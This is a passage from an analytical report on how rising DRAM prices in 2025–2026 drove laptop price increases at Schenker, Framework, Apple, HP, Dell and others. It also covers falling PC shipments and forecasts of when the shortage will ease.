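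A proper comparison would add up all of Schenker's price increases since mid-2025. This is impossible for the APEX 17 because XMG introduced it in November 2025, after memory prices had started to surge, and its first price may have included some of the increase. Models from 2026 have the same problem. One could compare them with the models they replaced, but a new processor or graphics chip also changes the price.

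Memory price rises during those few weeks appear to explain only part of the €350. Excluding Framework's figure, 32 GB costs €410–615 before tax at six times the mid-2025 price. The 13–18% rise that TrendForce forecast for the fourth quarter would add €63–132 to the laptop's price, including VAT. Small builders may face steeper increases, but even a 30% rise, the top of the range that Adata's chairman gave for the third quarter, would add at most €220.

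At least €130 must then have another cause. Most likely, Schenker was running out of memory it had bought at lower prices. If the modules in its August laptops had cost four times the mid-2025 price and the next batch cost six times, its cost per laptop would rise by €137–205 before tax, or €163–244 with VAT, even if the market price did not change between the two batches. Schenker would then be passing on the spring and summer increases in autumn. This would also explain why some series went up in price only in the second round, since the older parts may have run out at different times for different laptops.

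The exchange rate probably contributed less. Component suppliers usually charge in dollars, so a weaker euro makes almost every part more expensive for a German builder. If a laptop contains €1,500 of imported parts and the euro loses 3% against the dollar, the parts cost €46 more, which adds €55 to the price with VAT. The €1,500 and 3% are only illustrations, but they suggest that the euro could account for part of a €200–250 increase, though not most of it.

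A €350 increase is also small next to TrendForce's estimate that a $900 laptop would need to cost about 80% more to keep its margin. But that estimate covers the whole period since early 2025, and the APEX 17 is much more expensive, so memory makes up a smaller share of its price. At the September price level, its 32 GB of memory would cost €488–732 including VAT, or about 19–28% of €2,599.

### Whether Schenker widened its margins

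In September Schenker said that it wanted to pass on its actual purchase prices as directly as possible and that it was not generally raising its margins. In October it repeated that the new prices reflected higher procurement costs and were not meant to widen margins.

The pattern of the increases supports this to some extent. A company that only wanted more profit could have raised all its prices by the same percentage. Schenker raised some prices by €70 and others by €350, exempted several series at first, and lowered two surcharges. But a company might also vary its increases according to what customers are willing to pay, so the pattern doesn't rule out that Schenker profited from some of them.

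As with the $900 laptop, the answer depends on whether "margin" means an amount in euros or a percentage of the price. Of the €350 a customer pays, €56 is VAT and Schenker receives €294. If its gross margin on the APEX 17 was 15% before the increases, which is a guess, Schenker had €283 of the €1,890 pre-tax price left after direct costs.

| | Before | If costs rose by €250 | If costs rose by €294 |
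|---|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | €1,890 | €2,184 | €2,184 |
| Direct costs | €1,606 | €1,856 | €1,900 |
| Gross margin in euros | €283 | €328 | €283 |
| Gross margin as a percentage | 15% | 15% | 13% |

If costs rose by €250, Schenker could truthfully say its percentage margin was unchanged, though it would earn about €44 more per laptop. If costs rose by the full €294, it would earn the same amount per laptop and its percentage margin would shrink. Schenker's promise to pass on purchase prices "as directly as possible" seems closer to the second case, but the company didn't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

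Schenker's published figures show how fast component prices rose, but not how much of each laptop's cost those components make up. A sixfold rise in memory prices adds much more to the cost of a model with 64 GB than to one with 16 GB, and an index doesn't reflect that difference. Testing the claim would require the parts bill in euros for a single configuration before and after the increases, which Schenker has an obvious reason to keep from its competitors and suppliers.

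Ernicke writes that Schenker intends its prices to follow the current purchase price, which amounts to pricing older stock at replacement cost. If Schenker had bought modules at four times the mid-2025 price and charged customers six times that price, it would gain €137–205 per laptop before tax until the old stock ran out.

Promotions could also change Schenker's margin even if starting prices stayed the same. If it sold many laptops at 12–20% off in July but few at a discount in October, it may have earned more per laptop in October even if its list prices only kept up with costs. Schenker may have offered the summer discounts to clear older models, so they aren't evidence that its normal margins are generous.

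Schenker's account is plausible. Its price increases are smaller than the rise in memory costs since mid-2025, and other parts also became more expensive. But the evidence doesn't show how the company's margins changed, and its profit per laptop may have risen somewhat.

### Graphics chips and other parts

Schenker said that circuit boards, electronic components, processors, graphics chips and graphics memory had also become more expensive. TrendForce's earlier reporting on processors and circuit boards supports part of this.

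Graphics memory matters more to Schenker than to a maker of office laptops. It is a type of DRAM, also made by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. An APEX 17 with an RTX 5070 has 12 GB of it in addition to 32 GB of working memory. In summer XMG charged €285 to upgrade from the RTX 5060 to the RTX 5070. Each graphics chip comes with a fixed amount of memory, so buyers can't choose less to save money, as they can with SO-DIMMs.

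The supply of graphics chips may also become a problem. In September, TechRadar relayed an unconfirmed report that Micron had stopped making its 2 GB modules of GDDR7, the current type of graphics memory, which could affect Nvidia's supply. If the report is correct, Schenker could do little about it, since it has to accept whatever price and quantity of graphics chips its suppliers offer.

These other costs make it harder to judge the price rises from memory prices alone. If memory explains €200 of a €350 increase, the remaining €150 could come from graphics chips and circuit boards, or from a wider margin. Schenker's surcharges of €120 for the RTX 5090 and €40 for a faster Ryzen processor suggest that it was pricing those parts separately instead of spreading their cost over all its customers.

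### The promise to cut prices again

Schenker also said that its laptop prices should come down when its purchase costs fall. Framework had just cut its prices and refunded customers after buying some memory more cheaply. By early October, Schenker had had little opportunity to keep its promise. The only reductions in its September announcement were lower surcharges for the RTX 5070, and they came with higher starting prices.

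Schenker expects supplies of DRAM and NAND to remain tight "through next year and beyond", Morales reports. This forecast covers only supply, so prices could keep rising in 2027 or merely stay high. Schenker has no special knowledge of the chip makers' plans, and warning that the shortage will last encourages customers to buy now. But it buys memory regularly, so it would notice early if suppliers began offering more.

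The promise has no date or formula, so if Schenker delayed a price cut, customers would struggle to tell whether it was still selling off expensive stock.

They can at least estimate how large a cut to expect from Geizhals's public prices. If the same kinds of SO-DIMMs fell from six times their July 2025 price to three times, 32 GB of memory would cost €205–308 less before tax. With VAT, the starting price of an APEX 17 should then drop by about €244–366, if other parts cost the same and the euro doesn't move much. A much smaller cut several months after such a fall would be good evidence that Schenker had widened its margin.

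## How other PC makers passed on the cost

Other PC makers faced the same rise in memory prices as Schenker but passed on the cost at different times and in different ways. Framework changed its prices almost every month, while Apple waited until June 2026 and then raised prices by up to $300 overnight. Some makers put less memory in their laptops.

### Framework's near-monthly changes

Framework published the most detailed record of its price changes. Its chief executive, Patel (2026), explained them in *Navigating the volatile silicon market*, a blog post with fourteen dated updates between 17 December 2025 and 6 November 2026. In the original post, Patel announced a 50% increase in the price of DDR5 for the DIY Edition, a laptop that customers assemble themselves. He promised to raise prices only to cover higher costs and to lower them again when costs fell. Customers who had already ordered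 kept the old price.

From 24 December, Framework priced memory at the average price it had paid for the modules in stock. The table starts from September 2025, when Framework charged $40 for 8 GB and $480 for 96 GB.

| Date | DDR5 price per gigabyte | Multiple of September 2025 price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5 | 1 |
| First increase, late 2025 | about $7.50 | 1.5 |
| 24 December 2025 | $10 | 2 |
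| 11 February 2026 | $12–16 | 2.4–3.2 |
| 9 March 2026 | $13–18 | 2.6–3.6 |

Framework's DDR5 prices then changed little until November, although TrendForce expected contract prices to rise about 60% in the second quarter. In May Patel wrote that suppliers' DDR5 prices had been fairly stable for months. Framework buys partly from module makers and distributors, whose prices had probably risen ahead of contract prices in the winter, and retail prices fell at the end of March. Framework had also built up stock, which lasted until autumn. On 6 November it raised the prices of its 16, 32 and 48 GB modules because some of the cheaper stock had run out.

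Framework based its memory prices on average cost, which kept them below the market price for much of this period and attracted resellers. A reseller could order a laptop with memory, return the laptop and sell the modules. Framework therefore began requiring customers who returned a laptop to return its memory too. It had already removed almost all standalone memory modules from its online shop in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Framework stops selling standalone RAM to ward off scalpers*.

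### The July jump and the September refunds

Framework nearly doubled the price of memory for its Laptop 13 Pro, which it announced in April 2026. The Intel version uses LPCAMM2, a replaceable module that carries LPDDR5X, the memory other makers usually solder to the main board. On 22 July, a 32 GB module went from $439 to $800 and a 64 GB module from $849 to $1,600, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026). Both now cost $25 per gigabyte, up from $13–14.

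Patel had expected LPCAMM2 to cost Framework a low-to-mid double-digit percentage more in the third quarter than in the second. Instead, the supplier asked for more than twice what Framework had paid for its existing stock. TrendForce's figures imply that average DRAM contract prices rose by about 85% between the first and third quarters, so if Framework bought that stock early in the year, most of the doubling was in line with the market. If it bought the stock in the second quarter, its increase was far steeper than the average buyer's.

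The new prices were still below Framework's new purchase cost, according to Patel, and the company stood to lose more on orders placed at the old prices. If it had originally sold the 64 GB module at cost, a replacement would cost about $1,700 or more, and Framework would lose at least $850 on each old order it filled with one. The DIY Edition of the laptop started at only $1,199. Patel wrote that absorbing the increase would put the company's ability to operate at "real financial risk".

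Framework had enough modules for all existing orders, but too few of the larger ones. It filled the earliest orders as promised, then changed later 64 GB orders to 32 GB at the original 32 GB price and cut some 32 GB orders to 16 GB. Customers who accepted the change kept the old price per gigabyte. They could also cancel and get their deposit back, but anyone who still wanted 64 GB had to pay the new price.

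On 8 September Framework reversed part of the increase after buying a limited number of 32 and 64 GB modules from Micron at a lower cost. It refunded the difference to customers who had already received laptops at the higher price and cut the price of many waiting orders. On 29 September, after another shipment on the same terms, it extended the cut to all waiting and new orders. The lower price was still above the launch price, so the refund on a 32 GB module must have been less than $361.

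This is the clearest case of a PC maker cutting prices when its costs fell, and Framework went further than Patel's original promise by refunding part of completed sales. But it doesn't show how PC makers will behave when memory prices fall in general, because Framework had found a cheap batch while market prices were rising. Patel warned that the price would go up again if the company couldn't find more. In the same update, he announced higher prices for some ready-built laptops with DDR5, because Framework had sold the ones it had built with cheaper parts.

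### Apple's single large step

Apple kept its laptop prices unchanged through the steepest increases in memory costs. Then, on 25 June 2026, it raised the price of a MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 and that of the MacBook Neo, a budget laptop it had introduced only in March, from $599 to $699. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip* that the MacBook Pro was the same machine as before.

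Apple could wait partly because it already charged a lot for memory. TechRadar's *Is 8GB of RAM enough for a laptop in 2026?*, published before the increases, argued that Apple could give up some of its profit on memory upgrades instead of raising prices. Patel put the price Apple charged at $25 per gigabyte in December 2025, when Framework was paying about $10. Apple probably paid less than Framework because it buys so much memory, but even at $10 per gigabyte, an extra 16 GB would have cost it $160 and sold for $400. If that cost had doubled, Apple would still have made $80.

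This cushion exists only when a customer pays for extra memory. Someone who buys the cheapest MacBook Neo pays for no upgrade, so Apple has to cover the higher cost of memory from the base price. That may be why Apple raised the price of even its budget model.

The price of the MacBook Pro rose by 17.7% and that of the Neo by 16.7%. A company protecting its percentage margin would be expected to raise prices by similar percentages, but these increases don't prove that Apple was doing so. They could also be similar because more expensive laptops usually contain more memory and storage, so their costs rise by more dollars.

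For buyers, Apple's method differs from Framework's mainly in timing. A customer who bought the MacBook Pro on the Monday of that week paid nothing extra despite eight months of rising memory prices, while one who bought it on the Thursday paid $300 more. Framework's customers paid for each increase sooner, but in smaller steps, at least until July.

### Expiring quotes at Lenovo and Dell

Companies that buy hundreds of laptops usually ask for a quote, which fixes the price of a configuration for a set period. If memory gets more expensive before the customer orders, the PC maker bears the cost. Suppose a quote from late 2025 covered 1,000 laptops with $100 of memory in each. If the customer ordered a quarter later, after contract prices had risen by about 95%, the PC maker would pay an extra $95 per laptop, or $95,000 for the order. The customer can also wait, and will use the quote only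 if it has become a bargain.

In early December 2025, Lenovo was reportedly warning customers that all its PC and server quotes would expire on 1 January 2026 and that new ones would be much higher. It advised them to order as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware's *Dell and Lenovo set to increase server and PC costs* reports that Dell was considering increases of 15–20% from mid-December. It also cites a report in The Register that Dell, Lenovo and HP were planning increases of 15% for servers and 5% for PCs. The figures are compatible if Dell's 15–20% applied mainly to servers, which contain much more memory than PCs.

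A 5% price increase would roughly have covered the rise in DRAM costs up to that point. If DRAM made up 8–10% of a laptop's parts bill in mid-2025, the 66% rise in contract prices by the fourth quarter added 5–7% to the bill. A 5% increase would not have covered the next quarter's near doubling of contract prices. Even before that quarter, laptops with a lot of memory probably went up by more than 5%. Zuhair's *You Might Soon See 8GB Laptops Everywhere* mentions reports of Dell price increases of hundreds of dollars.

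Lenovo's warning of higher prices is surprising because less than two weeks earlier the company had said it had enough memory for all of 2026. It may have secured the chips without fixing their price, and it may also have based its PC prices on what replacing the chips would cost. Announcing a deadline before prices rise also encourages customers to order early, and a PC maker with a large stockpile can fill those orders with memory it bought for less. The reports don't show which of these reasons mattered most.

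### Acer's late increases

In September 2026, Acer expected PC prices to rise by another 5–20% in the fourth quarter, even though memory supply was improving, according to TweakTown's *Acer warns PC prices could rise by up to 20%* (2026). Acer thought average selling prices might peak in mid-2027 and ease later that year.

Laptop prices could rise even as supply improved because contract prices were still rising and shop prices lag behind them. TrendForce's figures for a $900 laptop suggest that DRAM had reached roughly 30% of the cost of parts by the third quarter of 2026. The 13–18% rise it forecast for PC DRAM in the fourth quarter would therefore add about 4–6% to that cost, which accounts for the bottom of Acer's range. An increase of 20% would have to include earlier rises in memory costs that had not yet reached the shops, or more expensive processors and other parts.

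A 5–20% increase would hit buyers of cheap laptops hardest, because they have the least to spend. BGR's *Is There Any Point In Buying A Laptop With 8GB RAM* gives a 2026 price of $429 for an Acer Aspire with 8 GB of memory, which such an increase would raise to $450–515.

Acer's forecast is about PC prices in general and doesn't commit the company to a price list. It gave shops and customers a reason to buy before the end of September, much as Lenovo's deadline had.

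### Less memory for the same money

Besides fitting a smaller SSD, a PC maker can install 8 GB of memory instead of 16. Around the end of 2025, TrendForce expected 8 GB to become the standard for mid-range laptops again, according to Club386's *8GB laptops may become the new norm, due to RAM shortage*. By June 2026, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus had raised prices or cut the memory in their products, Oreskovic reported.

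A PC maker that halves a laptop's memory still spends more on memory if the price per gigabyte has more than doubled. At Framework's September 2025 price of $5 per gigabyte, 16 GB cost $80. At $15 per gigabyte, about what Framework charged in March 2026, 8 GB costs $120. At $30 per gigabyte, six times the September price, 8 GB costs $240, three times what 16 GB cost originally, so the PC maker will probably have to raise the laptop's price as well. Large brands pay less per gigabyte than Framework's customers do, but the proportions are the same.

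For the buyer, the missing 8 GB amounts to a price increase of at least the cost of adding it. In a laptop with a socket for another module, that was about $120 in March at Framework's prices. If the memory is soldered to the board, the buyer can't add any and may have to replace the laptop sooner.

Tom's Hardware's *8GB of RAM is back on laptops* argues that people who only use a browser and a few light programs should be able to buy a cheaper machine. BGR agrees that 8 GB is enough for streaming and light browsing but expects frequent slowdowns. An 8 GB laptop is a reasonable choice for a buyer who knows these limits. Selling less memory at the same price hides an increase only when the model name also stays the same and the buyer doesn't check the specification.

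Configurations with less memory also rose in price later. In November 2026, Framework raised the price of its ready-built Laptop 12 with 8 GB after selling the machines it had made with cheaper memory.

Framework also sells the DIY Edition with no memory or drive, and Patel encouraged customers to look for cheaper modules elsewhere. A customer who can reuse 32 GB from an old laptop saves $416–576 at the March prices. Anyone else has to add the price of memory to the price of the laptop. The option is less useful for the Intel version of the Laptop 13 Pro, because few people have a spare LPCAMM2 module.

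Dropping cheaper models raises a company's average selling price even if no model's price changes. If a company sells 100 laptops at $500 and 100 at $1,000, its average price is $750. If it drops the $500 model and still sells 100 of the other, the average rises by a third, to $1,000. Customers who wanted to spend $500 have to pay more or go elsewhere, but comparing the $1,000 laptop's price before and after would show no increase.

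Framework did something similar in June, when it paused production of its 250 GB Storage Expansion Card, a small, cheap plug-in drive, because the flash memory had become many times more expensive. It apparently doubted that enough customers would pay a higher price.

### How much HP absorbed

Company accounts can show price changes that price lists miss, because they reflect discounts, smaller configurations and changes in the range. HP's PC revenue rose by 14% to $11.8 billion in the quarter to 31 October 2026, while the number of PCs it shipped fell by 29%, according to TechPowerUp's *HP Inc. Reports Fiscal 2026 Full Year and Fourth Quarter Results*. HP therefore received about 61% more per PC than a year before, with increases of about 71% for business PCs and 35% for consumer ones.

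24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026) reports that the operating margin of HP's PC division, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 5.8% to 3.0%. The table combines these figures, with revenue per PC a year earlier set at 100.

| Per PC | August–October 2025 | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 160.6 |
| Costs | 94.2 | 155.7 |
| Operating profit | 5.8 | 4.8 |

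For every $100 HP had previously charged for a PC, its costs rose by $61.50 and its revenue by $60.60, so on average it recovered about 98% of the increase. Its margin nearly halved, mainly because the price rose sharply while the profit per PC fell slightly. HP would have had to charge only about 3% more to keep its margin at 5.8%, assuming it lost no sales. Its total profit on PCs fell by about 41%, from roughly $600 million to $354 million, mostly because it sold fewer machines.

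The 98% figure probably overstates pass-through, because HP sold a larger share of expensive models, which raises both revenue and costs per PC even when no prices change. If that shift alone would have raised each by 27%, HP recovered about 93% of the remaining cost increase.

HP also received tariff refunds worth $0.15 per share, or about $137 million. If it booked all of that in the PC division, the division's margin without the refunds was below 2%. Pass-through falls to about 88% after allowing for both the refunds and the better models. Under any of these assumptions, HP's customers paid for most of the cost increase.

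HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said memory and storage rose from 15–18% of the cost of its PC parts in November 2025, the start of the financial year, to close to 40% by the final quarter (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). If the other parts cost the same as before, spending on memory and storage per PC rose to between three and almost four times its earlier level, and the total cost of parts rose by 37–42%. That spending rose less than DRAM prices, which rose sixfold, but HP's figures start later and include SSDs, whose prices rose less. The rest of the increase in revenue per PC must come from other parts, better models or HP's other costs.

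Parkhill said that AI PCs, which have a processor designed to run AI programs on the machine, made up nearly 60% of shipments, above HP's target of 50%. Tom's Hardware blames the earlier disappearance of 8 GB laptops on the move towards AI PCs. HP's sales therefore don't look like a general return to cheap machines with little memory, though laptops of that kind may be common among its consumer models.

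### Why Dell's margin fell less

Dell's PC revenue rose by 3% to $12.9 billion in the quarter to 30 October 2026, but its operating profit on PCs fell by 6% to $704 million, according to Dell Technologies (2026). Its margin fell from about 6.0% to 5.5%, a much smaller fall than HP's. Dell's results don't include unit sales, so the same calculation per PC isn't possible.

Businesses accounted for $11.3 billion of Dell's PC revenue, or about 88%, and revenue from them grew by 6% while consumer revenue fell by 15%, according to 凤凰网科技's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026). HP's growth rates imply that businesses made up about three quarters of its PC revenue. Since businesses are less likely than households to postpone a purchase, Dell could probably pass on more of its costs than HP.

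Dell's server business, which earned 91% of the operating profit of the company's two main divisions, may also have helped. It buys large amounts of memory, which should give Dell more influence with chip makers than PCs alone would. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026) reports that Dell's inventories rose from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year. Much of that is probably for AI servers, and rising prices inflate the figure, so it isn't evidence that Dell stockpiled laptop memory.

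Dell made enough profit from servers to sell PCs at a loss and take customers from HP, but it evidently chose not to. *Dell and HP beat expectations, but their fortunes are diverging* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Dell's PC division as dwarfed by AI server sales, and the company may have seen little reason to spend its server profit on a shrinking market.

### Why large brands can wait longer

A large brand can delay price increases because it has contracts, inventory and credit from its suppliers. HP's accounts show that at the end of October 2026 it held 84 days of inventory and its customers took an average of 39 days to pay, which makes 123 days between receiving parts and being paid for the finished PC. HP took 155 days to pay its suppliers, so on average it had its customers' money about a month before it had to pay for the parts.

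HP can leave much of the financing to its suppliers, but a small builder that pays on delivery would have to finance all 123 days itself. If it needed $1 million of memory every month, it would have about $4 million tied up, and that amount would double if memory prices doubled.

Despite HP's size, its contracts and inventory mostly delayed the higher memory costs by a few months. In February 2026 Parkhill said memory prices were roughly doubling each quarter, broadly in line with TrendForce's contract figures. HP had protected its margins in the quarter to January, but she expected PC profits to stay below the company's long-term range for the rest of the financial year.

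Large brands can also look for new suppliers. Acer, HP and Asus have reportedly begun using small amounts of memory from China's CXMT in laptops sold in Asia (Barr, 2026, *The RAM Crisis Is Forcing PC Makers to Team Up*). A brand that sells millions of laptops can test another company's chips and use them in only one region. The amounts are too small to have lowered costs much, and political opposition in the United States to Chinese memory limits how much of it these companies can use. Framework also tried new suppliers, and in June it switched to an Adata SSD whose 1 TB version was cheaper than the 500 GB drive it replaced.

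Lenovo and Dell had far more memory and better terms than Framework, but they were planning price increases within weeks of its first one. Apple waited until June. Lenovo and Dell probably moved sooner because they sell heavily to businesses, which had reason to accept a higher price if the next quote was likely to be higher still, while Apple could use its profit on upgrades to absorb the higher costs for a while.

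Small companies have less choice. In July, Framework charged less for its new modules than they cost, but it could do so only for new orders and for a limited time. It had no server division to make up the loss. It also didn't have enough large modules to fill old orders, so some customers who had ordered 64 GB got 32 GB.

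## Falling PC sales and forecasts of when the shortage will end

Many PC buyers avoided the higher prices for a while by buying in early 2026, before most of the increases. By the third quarter, PC makers were shipping about a fifth fewer machines than a year earlier. Memory prices kept rising despite this drop. Forecasts of when the shortage will ease range from mid-2027 to the end of 2030.

### Early purchases and the fall that followed

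PC makers shipped 65.6 million machines in the first quarter of 2026, 2.5% more than a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC. *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence* (Bouchard and Ngatia, 2026) attributed most of this growth to expected increases in component prices, new products and the move away from Windows 10. Counterpoint measured growth of 3.2% and described it as "frontloading demand", according to Notebookcheck's *Fear over memory prices boosts PC market* (2026). Lenovo executives had been urging customers to buy soon.

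Buying early made sense for many people. In June, IDC expected average PC prices to rise 17% over the year. If a $900 laptop lasts five years, replacing it six months early wastes a tenth of its life, or $90. A 17% price rise would add $153 to the price of a new one. On these figures, anyone who expected to replace a laptop within about ten months saved money by buying right away.

| Quarter of 2026 | IDC shipments | IDC change on the year | Another firm's figures |
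|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.6 million | +2.5% | Counterpoint: +3.2% |
| Second | 68.2 million | −4.9%, later revised to −3.8% | Omdia: 65.7 million, about −3.5% |
| Third | 62.7 million | −20.1% | Gartner: 55.4 million, −22.4% |

The second-quarter fall followed nine quarters of growth, according to Ubrani and Bouchard's *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (2026). Notebooks fell by 4.2% and desktops by 1.3%, according to Omdia's figures in Cyprus Mail's *global pc market hit by rising costs and delayed demand* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) and from IANS's *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026), which reports Gartner's data. The fall was the worst IDC has recorded for a third quarter, according to Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026). The firms' totals differ by millions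 of machines, presumably because they don't all count the same products, but their percentages are close.

Small makers lost sales first. Companies outside IDC's top five shipped 6.2% fewer PCs in the first quarter, when the market was still growing, and 10.5% fewer in the second. Buyers were still keen in those months, so many of these companies probably sold less because they couldn't get enough memory. By the third quarter, shipments from Lenovo, HP and Dell had each fallen by more than 20% as well. These three had the best access to chips, so weak demand more likely explains their decline.

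IDC counts a PC as shipped once the maker sends it to a distributor, so its figures depend on how much shops and distributors stock as well as how much customers buy. Adding the quarters together removes some of this distortion. On IDC's revised figures, makers shipped about 197 million PCs in the first nine months of 2026, 7.9% fewer than the 214 million in the same period of 2025. If demand was 7.9% lower in every quarter, makers shipped nearly 10 million PCs in the first half that they would otherwise have shipped in the third quarter. That estimate is probably too high, because laptops cost much more by summer and demand had probably weakened further.

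Notebooks followed the same pattern. TrendForce forecasts that shipments will fall 9.4% for the year, with 53% of them in the first half and 47% in the second. If the second half normally accounts for 53% of the year's shipments, this forecast means that makers shipped about 2% more notebooks in the first half than a year before and will ship about 20% fewer in the second.

IDC and Gartner explain the third-quarter fall differently. IDC blames the stock that makers and distributors had built up before the price rises, which left little demand for the summer. Gartner's Namrata Banerjee told IANS that the cause was higher prices, scarce components and a shift to expensive models "rather than excess inventory". IDC's account explains the timing better. Prices had been rising for months, but the year-on-year fall in shipments went from 3.8% to 20.1% in a single quarter, and shipments dropped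 9.1% from the second quarter to the third, when they normally rise. Gartner's account explains why the total for the year is down, since early purchases only move sales from one quarter to another.

IDC expects PC shipments to keep falling in 2027, which suggests that early buying isn't the main cause of the decline. If it were, shipments should recover once distributors have sold their stock. IDC's December forecast, reported in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), is for 255 million PCs in 2026, down 13.9%, and 227 million in 2027, down another 11.2% and the lowest total since 2005. Subtracting shipments for the first nine months of 2026 from that year's forecast leaves about 58 million for the fourth quarter, around 30% fewer than a year before. In June, IDC had expected a 20% fall for that quarter.

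IDC's 2027 forecast of 227 million PCs works out to about 57 million a quarter, almost the same as the implied figure for late 2026. IDC therefore expects sales to stay at their new low level through 2027 rather than keep falling.

### Higher prices or the end of Windows 10

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Many older PCs can't run Windows 11, so their owners had a reason to buy new ones. This raised sales in 2025, so sales would probably have dipped in 2026 even if memory had stayed cheap.

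IDC's forecasts give a rough idea of how large that dip would have been. In November 2025, after the Windows 10 deadline had passed, the firm expected shipments to fall by 2.4% in 2026. By March it expected a fall of 11.3% (Ubrani and Reith, 2026, *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*), and by December 13.9%. The end of the Windows upgrades was already expected in November, so it can hardly explain the additional 11.5 percentage points. The memory shortage explains most of them, though probably not all. IDC also mentions a weaker economy, and Bouchard and Ngatia describe higher freight and energy costs caused by conflict in the Middle East.

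The Windows deadline probably affects the year-on-year fall in the third quarter more than the fall for the full year, because the summer of 2025 was the last chance to upgrade in time. As an illustration, if those upgrades had raised shipments in the third quarter of 2025 by 5%, the fall in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about 16% without them instead of 20%.

Rising prices also suggest that costs and scarcity, rather than a simple slump in demand, reduced PC sales. When fewer people want PCs, makers usually offer discounts. But in the second quarter of 2026, makers' revenue rose while shipments fell, because they "are pushing through price increases faster than demand is dropping", as Jitesh Ubrani of IDC put it.

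Apple provides another partial test, since its computers don't run Windows 10. Its shipments grew by 9.1% in the first quarter and 10.1% in the second, while its laptop prices stayed the same until 25 June. After it raised them, its shipments fell too in the third quarter, although less than those of the other five largest makers. The comparison is imperfect because Apple also introduced the cheap MacBook Neo in March, and some of its new customers were probably switching from Windows 10. But the end of Windows upgrades is a poor explanation for the fall in Apple's shipments.

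### Fewer PCs for about the same money

Worldwide PC prices were on average 34.8% higher in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year before, and the average Windows laptop in North America cost 60.5% more, according to IDC figures in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* (Brecher, 2026). The averages rose partly because cheap models disappeared.

For 2027, IDC expects the average price to rise by another 15.7%. With 11.2% fewer PCs, total spending would rise by about 3%. The buyers who drop out would mostly be those who wanted a cheap PC. Makers earn little on entry-level PCs and can't absorb much of the extra cost, as 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026) explains. Businesses have cut back more selectively. According to Gartner, they are buying workstations and AI PCs for particular purposes instead of replacing whole fleets.

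The unsold stock has given consumers a brief chance to buy at lower prices. In October Ubrani expected nervous distributors to offer promotions, though nowhere near the prices of a year before. In December IDC advised buyers not to wait, because some holiday deals still offered laptops with 16 GB of memory for under $500 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects no comparable offers at Christmas 2027, by which time makers will have used up the memory and SSDs they bought more cheaply.

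### Why weak PC demand hasn't made memory cheaper

The fall in PC sales frees too little memory to lower its price, although a fall of this size would normally make PC parts cheaper. If PCs use 15% of the world's DRAM, the same guess used earlier to estimate the effect of stockpiling, a 13.9% fall in shipments frees about 2% of all DRAM. Server customers could take all of it by buying just 5% more. KB Securities expected demand to exceed supply by more than ten percentage points in 2027, so the freed DRAM would close about a fifth of that gap.

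Chip makers can also refuse to sell cheaply to PC makers. For example, if a wafer brings in $100,000 as server modules, but PC makers with few customers offer only $80,000 for the same wafer as laptop memory, the chip maker switches some wafers to server chips. Laptop memory then becomes scarcer until the PC makers that still need it pay close to $100,000 per wafer again. Weak PC demand therefore reduces the number of chips PC makers get but hardly changes the price.

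Prices and shipments in autumn 2026 fit this explanation. Han reported in October that DRAM prices were rising much more slowly while chip makers kept restricting shipments. If the chip makers had been struggling to find customers, they would have tried to ship more.

The switch takes time because wafers take months to produce and server customers test modules before accepting them. If PC makers suddenly cancelled orders, prices could therefore fall for a while, particularly on the small spot market. If server customers stop wanting the chips, laptop memory prices will fall along with server memory prices, whatever PC buyers do.

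### Slower rises, stable prices and falling prices

Laptops become cheaper to build only when memory prices fall. Headlines about a cooling memory market can refer to falling prices, but they can also mean that prices are rising by less each quarter or holding steady.

TrendForce forecast in November that quarterly price increases would shrink during 2027. Counterpoint expected smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices from around the middle of 2027, according to EconoTimes. The table applies these forecasts to the module that cost $50 in mid-2025, using the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges. Counterpoint's forecast has no figures, so its row assumes that prices follow TrendForce's path until mid-2027 and then stay flat.

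| | Price of the module |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | $339 |
| End of 2027, slower rises (TrendForce) | $403 |
| End of 2027, stable from mid-year (Counterpoint) | $384 |
| If the stable price later falls by half | $192 |

The two forecasts differ by only $19, although one describes continued increases and the other a stable market. Even if prices then halved, the module would still cost almost four times as much as in mid-2025.

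Laptop prices would react about four months later, so the last of TrendForce's increases, in late 2027, would reach shops in early 2028. This fits IDC's forecast that device prices will peak in the second quarter of 2028. IDC expects PC prices to fall by only a few percent in the second half of that year, according to Brecher. In June, IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) had already stated that prices were unlikely to return to 2025 levels even with more memory capacity.

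### Who expects what

SK Hynix has the longest forecast. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that the shortage would be worst in 2027 and last through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports that Kwak repeated the 2030 date at the end of August, saying that demand from AI customers remained strong and that memory was no longer a simple standardised product. Kwak saw no sign of oversupply and expected any future downturn to be gradual. On 1 September, Hardware Compass' *SK hynix* (2026) reported that the company had previously expected tight supplies of conventional DRAM only until 2028, and that customers had since moved towards HBM built to their own requirements.

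The argument about custom products is reasonable for HBM, because a chip maker that designs a stack for one customer's processor is unlikely to produce thousands of surplus ones. The argument applies much less to DDR5, which is still a standard product, so laptop memory could become cheap again while HBM stays scarce.

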